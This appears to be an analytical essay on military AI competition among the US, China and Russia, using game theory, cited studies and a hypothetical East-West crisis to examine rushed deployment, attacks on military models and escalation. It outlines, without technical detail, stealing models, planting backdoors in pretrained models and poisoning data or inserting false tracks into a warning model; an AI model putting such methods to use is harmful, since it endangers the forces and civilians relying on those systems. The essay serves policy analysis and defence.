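In the rivalry with China and Russia, Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of caution is a gamble that makes sense only if the advantage lost by waiting outweighs the damage an enemy could do to a poorly tested system. Rivalry affects both the advantage and the damage. It also affects when a state breaks into an opponent's networks and what it does with any weaknesses it finds.

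### To rush or to test

Suppose two hostile states have each built a new targeting system. Each can test it fully before fielding it or rush it into service, and neither knows what the other will choose. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of the states, on an invented scale where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 3 | 1 |
| State rushes | 4 | 2 |

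Rushing earns a state one point more than testing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at a summit on military AI in February 2026 that governments were facing one. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed a non-binding declaration that called for robust testing, among other things. China and the United States did not, though the United States had endorsed a more modest text before. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate.

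So far the game has not included attacks. Let *L* be the average loss a state should expect from fielding an untested system, which the rival may fool or corrupt. Rushing is then worth 4 − *L* if the rival tests and 2 − *L* if it rushes, while testing is still worth 3 and 1 respectively. If *L* is greater than 1, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Expected loss *L* | Better choice | Result for each state |
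|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rush | 2 |
| 0.5 | Rush | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | Rush | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | Test | 3 |

A state's belief that its rival can attack its AI systems can therefore slow a race as well as drive it. A modest threat is the worst kind, because it damages both states' systems without leading either state to test them. Lohn made a related point in 2020, suggesting that American attacks on machine learning might help to stop adversaries from fielding worrying AI weapons.

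Only losses that testing would prevent count towards *L*. Suppose a successful attack means a loss of 5 points and the enemy is certain to try one. If testing, and the repairs that follow it, cut the attack's chance of success from 40 percent to 10, then *L* is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 and testing is the better choice. If they cut it only to 30 percent, *L* is 0.5 and rushing is better. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers, which weakens the case for waiting because the delay may add little protection.

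The two states may also face different losses. Suppose *L* is 0.5 for one state, North, and 1.5 for the other, South. North rushes and gets 3.5, while South tests and gets 1, because rushing too would leave it with only 0.5. But if South builds up its counter-AI forces until North's *L* exceeds 1, both states will test and South will get 3. South therefore has a strong incentive to invest in attacks, even if it would prefer a slower race. The buildup works only if North believes South can carry out such attacks, however, and the surest way to convince North is to demonstrate one, which would also show North what to repair.

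### What the game leaves out

The gain from rushing may depend on what the rival does. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind such rivalries. Suppose that a state which tests while its rival rushes gets 0 instead of 1, and that *L* is 1.5. Testing then yields 3 and rushing 2.5 if the rival tests, but testing yields 0 and rushing 0.5 if the rival rushes, so each state does best to copy the other. This game is called the Stag Hunt, after hunters who could catch a stag together but chase rabbits because each fears that the others will.

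In a Stag Hunt, a state that expects its rival to rush will rush too, so talk of a race can start one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the real danger for each country is a perceived race that makes everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind. The warning does not apply to the original game, where each state rushes whatever it believes about the other.

Real states also deal with each other repeatedly, which Jervis thought makes cooperation easier, as do inspections and splitting one large bargain into many small ones. Inspections would be awkward here, because a full record of a system's tests is also a list of its weaknesses. A government that rushes gets the benefits immediately, but suffers most of *L* only if war comes, perhaps under its successors.

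Nobody knows the true values. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, lists "deep uncertainty" about the effects of military AI among its most important findings. Even the value of being first is disputed. The Cipher Brief reports estimates that openly published Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, but calls that lead effectively meaningless militarily because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. If so, a state gains little by rushing, and a small *L* is enough to make testing worthwhile. Aaron Estes of the security company Binary Defense told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys faster and has better operational data.

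### Breaking in before a war

Hoffman argued in 2021 that using machine learning to defend computer networks gives rivals a new reason to hack each other early.

An attacker who wants to be sure of beating a defensive model needs to know how it works. The models that guard a state's most important networks may not be on sale, and probing one may alert its owner. The attacker could practise on a substitute, but might not know how closely it matches the target. A more reliable method is to break into the developers' training network and copy the model or its data. Another is to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model or code library that the developers use. This work must begin long before the attack, sometimes while the model is still in development.

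A defender needs to know in advance which attacks to prepare for, because training a model against one attack may leave it open to another. The attacker's own network is a good place to find out. If the defender finds the actual malware there, it may not have to retrain anything, because it can write an ordinary signature for the file and send it to every network it protects. Hoffman cites a US Cyber Command programme that published what it had learned about adversaries' malware so that companies could defend themselves.

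Attackers and defenders both have reason to enter each other's networks before a conflict. Hoffman compares the contest to poker, in which the best move depends on the other player's cards.

He assumed that machine learning would deliver sophisticated, automated network defence on a large scale, at least for leading powers such as China and the United States, and that the weaknesses found in research would persist in those systems. He did not try to judge how likely these assumptions were to hold, and he called the result a possible worst case.

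The problem could persist even if researchers learned to build robust models. Defenders would no longer need to spy for advance warning, but attackers who could not fool a finished model would have more reason to sabotage it during development. If models stay easy to fool, attackers can wait until a model is finished, while defenders have more reason to spy on them.

Hoffman's argument is more open to challenge on whether attackers will need to beat the model at all. He expects them to avoid doing so when they can, for example by stealing passwords. On a battlefield they may not need to hack anyone, since they can recover the whole model from a crashed drone. The argument therefore fits best where a model stays on a guarded server and protects something that attackers can't reach more easily another way. Hoffman also relied on the view that every adaptive attack needs expert tuning. AI agents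 can now do some of that tuning, so attackers need less time once they have stolen a model, though stealing it takes as long as before.

### The security dilemma

A state that finds an intruder in its network usually can't tell whether the intruder is looking for early warning of an attack on itself or preparing its own. The state may break into the intruder's network in return, which looks just as threatening to the intruder. Jervis called this kind of problem the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

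In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He called a world "doubly dangerous" if attack is easier and states can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

Counter-AI research is hard to recognise as defensive. Jervis described a similar difficulty with nuclear missile submarines. A state that wants to keep its own submarines safe has to study how an enemy might hunt them, and that research could also help it hunt the enemy's. Similarly, a red team that looks for ways to fool its own side's detector may find methods that also fool the enemy's.

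It is less clear that counter-AI makes attack easier than defence in Jervis's sense, where destroying an opponent's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Attackers usually win the contest over a single model, but if an invader's missiles rely on machine vision, decoys that fool it help the country under attack. Counter-AI makes the security dilemma worse mainly when it gives an advantage to the side that moves first, as it would if a backdoor could blind air defences in the opening hour of a war.

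Better testing, a second sensor and staff who can work by hand threaten nobody, because they make a force harder to defeat without helping it to invade. They may also make its government calmer. Jervis argued that states which can survive a surprise attack need not act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the deployment game, however, a good manual fallback also lowers *L*, which makes the consequences of rushing less serious but rushing more tempting.

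### Disclose, hide or use a weakness

If a state's researchers find a way to fool a rival's air-defence model, the state can disclose the weakness, keep it secret, or use it while it lasts.

Disclosing a flaw in a model may protect the state's own forces and its allies, since attacks often transfer between models. But it helps less than disclosing a flaw in ordinary software, because retraining a model is less reliable than patching software. Disclosure also warns the rival, so a state might prefer to repair its own models quietly and tell only its closest allies, though each ally it tells makes a leak more likely.

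A state can keep an attack available by keeping it secret, but its rival may remove the weakness at any time, even by accident, when it retrains its model. If the chance of this is 10 percent a month, the attack has a 53 percent chance of still working after six months and 28 percent after a year. If the rival replaces its models so often that the monthly chance is 50 percent, the attack has only a 1.6 percent chance of still working after six months. The state may not find out that its attack has stopped working until it tries to use it.

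Early use avoids that decay, and Hoffman warns of a "use it or lose it" dilemma in a crisis. How strong the pressure is depends on how likely war already looks. Let *w* be the chance of war if the state waits, *V* the value of the attack in that war, and *C* the cost of the war. If the state strikes now, it starts the war for certain and gets *V* − *C*. If it waits, it has to fight only with probability *w*, and the weakness survives until then with probability *s*, so the state expects *w*(*sV* − *C*). Striking first is better when

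*V* / *C* > (1 − *w*) / (1 − *ws*)

The table shows what share of the war's cost the attack would have to offset.

| Chance of war if the state waits | Weakness 90% likely to survive | Weakness 50% likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 18% |

A weakness that won't last creates almost no pressure to strike when war is unlikely, because the attack would have to be worth nearly as much as the whole war costs. But an attack that offset less than a fifth of that cost could be enough if war looks almost certain. Jervis quotes the German chancellor Bismarck making a similar point, that no government would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment if it thought war was inevitable.

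Frequent retraining therefore makes a stockpile of secret attacks less valuable, which should discourage states from building one. But it also increases the pressure on states to use any attacks they hold once a crisis begins.

The figures in the table apply to an attack that is certain to work if the state uses it now. If the chance is one in two, every figure doubles, and in five of the six cases the attack would have to be worth more than the entire cost of the war. Attackers can seldom rehearse against the real system, so this uncertainty is an important reason for restraint. The formula omits the fear that the enemy will strike first, which is a reason to attack sooner. Hoffman points out that a defender who discovers a critical flaw in its own model and cannot repair it quickly may also consider acting before the enemy can exploit it.

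### Haste without a rival

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military AI is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more states are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in a race at over 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25 percent. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its defence budget.

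The figure is old, and the 2027 request for Maven and its companion system alone comes to nearly half as much. This hardly matters on Wallace's definition, because even a tenfold increase over six years would have added only about one percentage point a year to the growth of the whole budget. But a small budget share doesn't show that states are being careful, and Scharre doesn't claim it does. He thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race", and warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also finds some use for the biological sense of "arms race", in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other, for example through camouflage and better eyesight. He applies it to the speed of warfare, but it suits the contest between attackers and defenders of models at least as well.

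Some of Scharre's examples count against the claim that rivalry causes haste. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, four crashes killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, although the programme took 25 years to reach operational service. Deadlines and budgets are enough to explain such shortcuts, and the recent cuts to the Pentagon's testing office also came with a promise of savings.

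Commerce is another cause. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that profit drives AI production and that the leading companies are not building weapons. The line between commercial AI and weapons is less clear now that Maven has used a commercial language model. The Pentagon's 30-day rule also ties military deployment to the companies' release dates, so competition for customers can speed it up even if China does nothing.

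An agreement with China would leave these causes in place. Rivalry still matters, because it gives an official who wants to skip tests an argument that is hard to answer in public. The best evidence that rivalry causes haste would be a programme that, unlike the V-22 and the F-35, cut its testing after news of a rival's progress while it had no deadline or budget problem.

States also share an interest in weapons that work. A commander doesn't want software that might attack friendly troops, whatever the enemy is doing. In the deployment game such accidents add to *L*, so a state may do best to test even if nobody can attack its models. Scharre recommends that states show each other they are investing in testing, which is expensive enough to make the signal believable. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more broadly that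 mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries, though they are discussing developing the most advanced AI, not fielding weapons.

The military's interest in reliability has limits. Scharre notes that armed forces accept accidents as part of their work, and that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. A military used to such losses may tolerate a model that a civilian company would withdraw.

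Lohn doubts that the United States should attack other states' models even when it can, because it is among the countries best placed to benefit from AI and so has the most to lose if such attacks become normal. Restraint might also help it recruit AI specialists. He accepts that adversaries will make their own decisions, but suggests that rules protecting civilian systems and critical infrastructure could be useful even if states attack each other's military AI in war. His case for restraint is strongest for a state that relies on many models.

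### Why China and Russia face different choices

By that reasoning, China should be cautious too. In their March 2026 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies called it the most capable competitor in AI, and it plans to use models throughout its forces. The deployment game assumes similar stakes on both sides, so it fits the United States and China fairly well. Hoffman's argument does too, since each country has models worth stealing and the skill to steal the other's. Because both are exposed, they also have something to bargain over.

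Neither side knows how large *L* is, however. China has not fought a recent war where it could try its methods, and the United States cannot be sure what those methods would do to its systems. Chinese officers who doubt their own software have a reason to test it for longer, but the army's newspaper also calls for faster adoption. If each side underestimates the other's counter-AI ability, both will rush to deploy and discover the true losses only in combat.

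Russia is weaker in AI and has long experience of electronic warfare, so it has fewer models to lose and less reason to want restraint. Its main methods, jamming and decoys, also need less preparation because they don't require a stolen copy of the enemy's model. Nor can an enemy restore a jammed radio link by retraining a detector. Russia is therefore under less pressure to spy early, or to use a method before it stops working, than a state that depends on secret flaws in particular models. It can test new methods immediately in Ukraine, though each use gives Ukraine a chance to adapt.

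This advantage may shrink as Russia puts more models on its own drones. Brekelmans described both Russia and China as moving very fast in AI. For now, Russian methods are easier to test against than Chinese ones, because Ukrainian forces encounter them every day and can record them. A drone that passes those tests may still fail against a Chinese attack that nobody outside China has seen.

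## How attacks on military AI could lead to escalation

A force whose software malfunctions in a crisis has to decide, sometimes within minutes, whether an enemy caused the fault. A mistake can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it could gain a decisive advantage by force, whether by striking first or by escalating. Since stability depends on what states believe, an attack on software can upset it without physical damage.

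### From a faulty output to a wider war

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A less sceptical officer might have reported the malfunction to his superiors as an attack. A trained model makes such a judgement harder, because its mistakes can look the same whether or not an enemy caused them.

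Mistaking an attack for a malfunction can delay escalation without preventing it. The victim restarts the system and goes on trusting it while the attacker still has access. The attacker may conclude that the victim is knowingly tolerating the interference, and so go further. If the victim then learns the truth, it has a series of hostile acts to answer instead of one. The harm may also exceed what the attacker intended. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a state may poison data only to fool a targeting system, but end up causing civilian deaths or economic losses.

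A victim that recognises an attack may still blame the wrong state. Saltini notes that attacking a military AI system often takes less skill and money than building one, so the suspects can include groups that couldn't build such a system. A third party that wanted two states to fight could also plant a false document on the open web, which wouldn't reveal who wrote it.

Losing a warning system is especially frightening because an enemy planning a first strike would want to blind its victim first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that even AI outside nuclear weapon systems can affect nuclear escalation, for example by making it easier to find and destroy the forces a state would use to retaliate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) says that a system for tracking these forces only has to look capable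 to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. This is presumably because a rival still has time to act before the system is finished.

Attacks on AI can also ease a state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate. Geist and Lohn report that participants at one of three RAND workshops in 2017 disagreed over whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear launchers. A group dominated by nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, replied that states would be able to fool the tracking models. If so, decoys could protect a state's ability to retaliate, which would give both sides a reason not to strike first.

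An attack on conventional forces can also affect nuclear ones, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both. Specialists call this entanglement. An attacker who wants to disrupt air defences may not know that the same data feeds a nuclear warning centre, and the victim may think the attacker did know. RAND has a project on how entanglement could cause unintended escalation between NATO and Russia.

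### RAND Europe's study and NATO's workshop

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe published on 29 September for the British Foreign Office, deals directly with these problems. It argues that most earlier work considered what happens when military AI functions well and neglected what happens when an enemy disrupts it. RAND Europe analysed five scenarios, chosen to illustrate the range of ways attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect stability.

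Three of the RAND study's findings match the routes above: confusion between faults and attacks, misplaced blame, and accidental attacks on nuclear command. The study also found that a system that only seems vulnerable can make British defence less credible to enemies and allies. An enemy could exploit this by claiming to have an attack it doesn't have. RAND concluded that attacks on AI "may tip" the balance in favour of the offence. The caution is sensible because decoys can also help defenders.

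RAND recommends that governments:

- raise these attacks in international forums on military AI;
- share information about threats and incidents with allies;
- review significant incidents afterwards to find their causes;
- train diplomats and defence officials as well as technical staff;
- make systems more robust and prepare fallbacks and recovery plans;
- set red lines, plan responses, and open communication channels with rivals.

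The first four would mostly help before or after a crisis. Once a warning system starts to malfunction, leaders can use only the fallbacks and channels that already exist.

Dominika Kunertova's Atlantic Council study, written in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, gives less cause for alarm. It found no new kind of vulnerability in AI, and Kunertova expects states to respond to the effects of an attack, above all its target, the damage and any deaths, whether or not AI was involved. The study began with a review of public documents and expert interviews, tested the resulting assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington, and then developed scenarios for the next decade.

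Participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and were asked to rank seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed.

| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, electronic warfare | First choices, often together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, lasers or microwaves | Second group |
| Economic sanctions | Useful later, not as an immediate response |
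| A nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics by electromagnetic pulse | Least likely, most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

The ranking seems to mix how escalatory a response is with how much participants would favour it. More importantly, the scenario was an attack *by* AI weapons on NATO, whereas RAND is concerned about attacks *on* AI. A country whose people are killed by drones can be fairly sure that something hostile has happened, but it may be very unsure of this when its warning model has been corrupted. The workshop is therefore reasonable evidence that experts wouldn't treat a drone swarm as a special category of attack, but little evidence of how they would respond to a failure of unknown cause.

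In its study, the Atlantic Council accepts that foreign interference is hard to tell from system failure, and that the speed and opacity of AI increase the risk of escalation by mistake. It considers it most plausible that AI will change warfare but good security will keep the risks manageable. In a less likely scenario, autonomous systems fight each other too fast for people to intervene, and states treat nuclear electromagnetic weapons as a legitimate response to AI. The Atlantic Council notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drone attacks among the air and space attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

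Their advice is harder to reconcile. RAND calls for clear red lines, while the Atlantic Council recommends "deterrence by ambiguity", in which NATO hides how its sensitive AI works. A government could do both by announcing which attacks it would respond to while keeping the workings of its systems secret. But the Atlantic Council also suggests giving commanders advance authority to act when time is short. This would prevent paralysis but remove the kind of late review that stopped American forces from boarding the Chinese ship.

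### What games can and cannot establish

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down.

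More reassuringly, the study also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment, although crewed systems seemed better at deterring an enemy. The study is exploratory by its own description, and its conclusions about escalation draw on a wargame.

A wargame can reveal a sequence of events that its designers hadn't thought of, but not how often that sequence would occur, because the players face no real casualties and the designers choose the situation, the options and usually what the technology can do. War on the Rocks has published a proposal for games that work like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. Running enough games would be difficult. If an AI failure raised the chance of escalation from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 games with the failure and 80 without it to have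 an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's AI. Its *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI automatically makes leaders reckless. It doesn't settle whether attacks on military AI could lead to escalation, because facing a capable rival is a different problem from dealing with a warning system that has just failed.

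### Eight hours with a faulty warning aid

Two hypothetical nuclear powers, East and West, are in a standoff over an island. East secretly inserts false aircraft tracks into West's air-defence network to hide its troop flights. Its planners don't know that the network also feeds West's missile-warning aid, a model that controls no weapons but combines satellite and radar data to estimate whether an attack is under way.

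| Hour | What happens | What West knows | What East knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | East inserts the false tracks | Nothing unusual | It has started a limited operation |
| 1 | The aid reports four missiles, withdraws the report two minutes later, then repeats it | The outputs conflict, and the satellite images show no launch | Its flights are getting through |
| 2 | Engineers find odd tracks in the data, and a software update from the day before | No missiles arrived, but the fault has two possible causes | Nothing about the warning aid |
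| 3 | West disperses its bombers as a precaution | Somebody may be trying to blind it | West is readying nuclear forces for no visible reason |
| 4 | East raises its own nuclear alert | East's alert would fit a planned first strike | It is only reacting to West |
| 5 | West turns the aid off, reads the sensors directly, and asks East whether it is interfering | The sensors work and show no launch | Its generals suspect what went wrong, but its diplomats have never heard of the operation |
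| 7 | East denies interfering and quietly ends the operation | The false tracks have stopped | Its own operation probably caused the alarm |
| 8 | Both sides begin to stand down | It still cannot prove who was responsible | An admission would reveal its access to the network |

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. During that time, West's leaders might believe the aid's false report of an attack and retaliate. Once the half hour has passed, they know the report was false, but they now fear that East is disabling their warning system before a real attack.

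How worried should they be? Suppose West's officers had already put the chance that East would tamper with the aid that day at 1 in 20. They think tampering would produce outputs like these half the time, and that an ordinary fault would do so on one day in a hundred. The chance that East has tampered with the aid is then

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72 percent

In peacetime they might have put the initial chance of tampering at 1 in 1,000, and the same outputs would have raised it to only about 5 percent. The crisis makes identical software behaviour seem more likely to be the result of tampering.

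A more reliable system produces fewer false alarms, but each one is more likely to be mistaken for sabotage. If ordinary faults of this kind occurred on one day in ten instead of one in a hundred, the crisis figure would fall from 72 percent to 21 percent.

Tampering does not prove that a first strike is coming. But if West's leaders thought that one such intrusion in ten would precede a first strike, the chance of a strike would be about 7 percent, and few governments would ignore that risk.

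The example deliberately assumes bad luck. Real officers might wait for the engineers before moving any bombers. The Atlantic Council's emphasis on effects also suggests a mild response, since nobody has been hurt. West recovers quickly once its officers read the sensors themselves, which they can do only if they have kept that skill. But East cannot correct the mistake by being careful, because it doesn't know how West's networks connect, and West has good reason not to tell it.

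### What governments have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision, so a model that advises the people making it, such as West's warning aid, would comply. The newspaper describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command.

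In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

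In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo proposes that one trigger for using the channel could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The two governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants both leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command.

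Most of this concerns harm that AI causes, so it applies only loosely to West's problem. West would have to tell East, during a standoff, that its own warning system was unreliable. The channel would be more useful to East, which could call to say that it had interfered only with air defences, if it were willing to admit that.

Progress since then has consisted mostly of statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By late November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

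On 20 November, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would also restrict very little. The American campaign against Iran met that standard, since officers ordered the strikes that Maven helped to plan.

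Russia is outside the US-Chinese arrangements. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, nine months after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

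Wider forums have not bound China, Russia or the United States either. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at February's summit on military AI. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but such resolutions are only recommendations, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

### Could anyone check?

A promise to keep a human in control is hard to verify. Inspectors under New START could count missiles and warheads. Inspectors at a command centre might see an officer approve each decision, but not whether the officer had weighed the evidence or just accepted the software's recommendation. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left, and would be reluctant to allow a thorough examination that would expose the software's weaknesses.

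Most participants in the last 2017 RAND workshop doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and many thought it would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers. Others had suggested monitoring things that are easier to see. Geist and Lohn mention the sensor platforms that a nuclear tracking system would need and the few factories that make advanced chips. Limits on chips could slow the training of large models, but a warning aid or a detector may need too little computing for such limits to matter.

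States could also promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command, warning and communication systems. India and Pakistan have a related agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and exchange lists of them every January. Each state could partly verify such a promise by monitoring its own networks, without inspecting anyone else's. But it would miss some intrusions and struggle to prove who was behind others. The security dilemma would also remain, because the victim would have to guess each intruder's purpose.

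A workable list would be hard to write. If West included every satellite and link that serves its nuclear forces, it would also protect much of its conventional force, and East would probably refuse. If West listed only purely nuclear systems, East could keep the promise and still set off the crisis described above. West could solve part of the problem without a treaty or inspectors by giving its warning centre separate data links, so that false aircraft tracks never reached the aid. But West would have to pay for a second network, and East would feel safe attacking the first only if it believed the two were separate.
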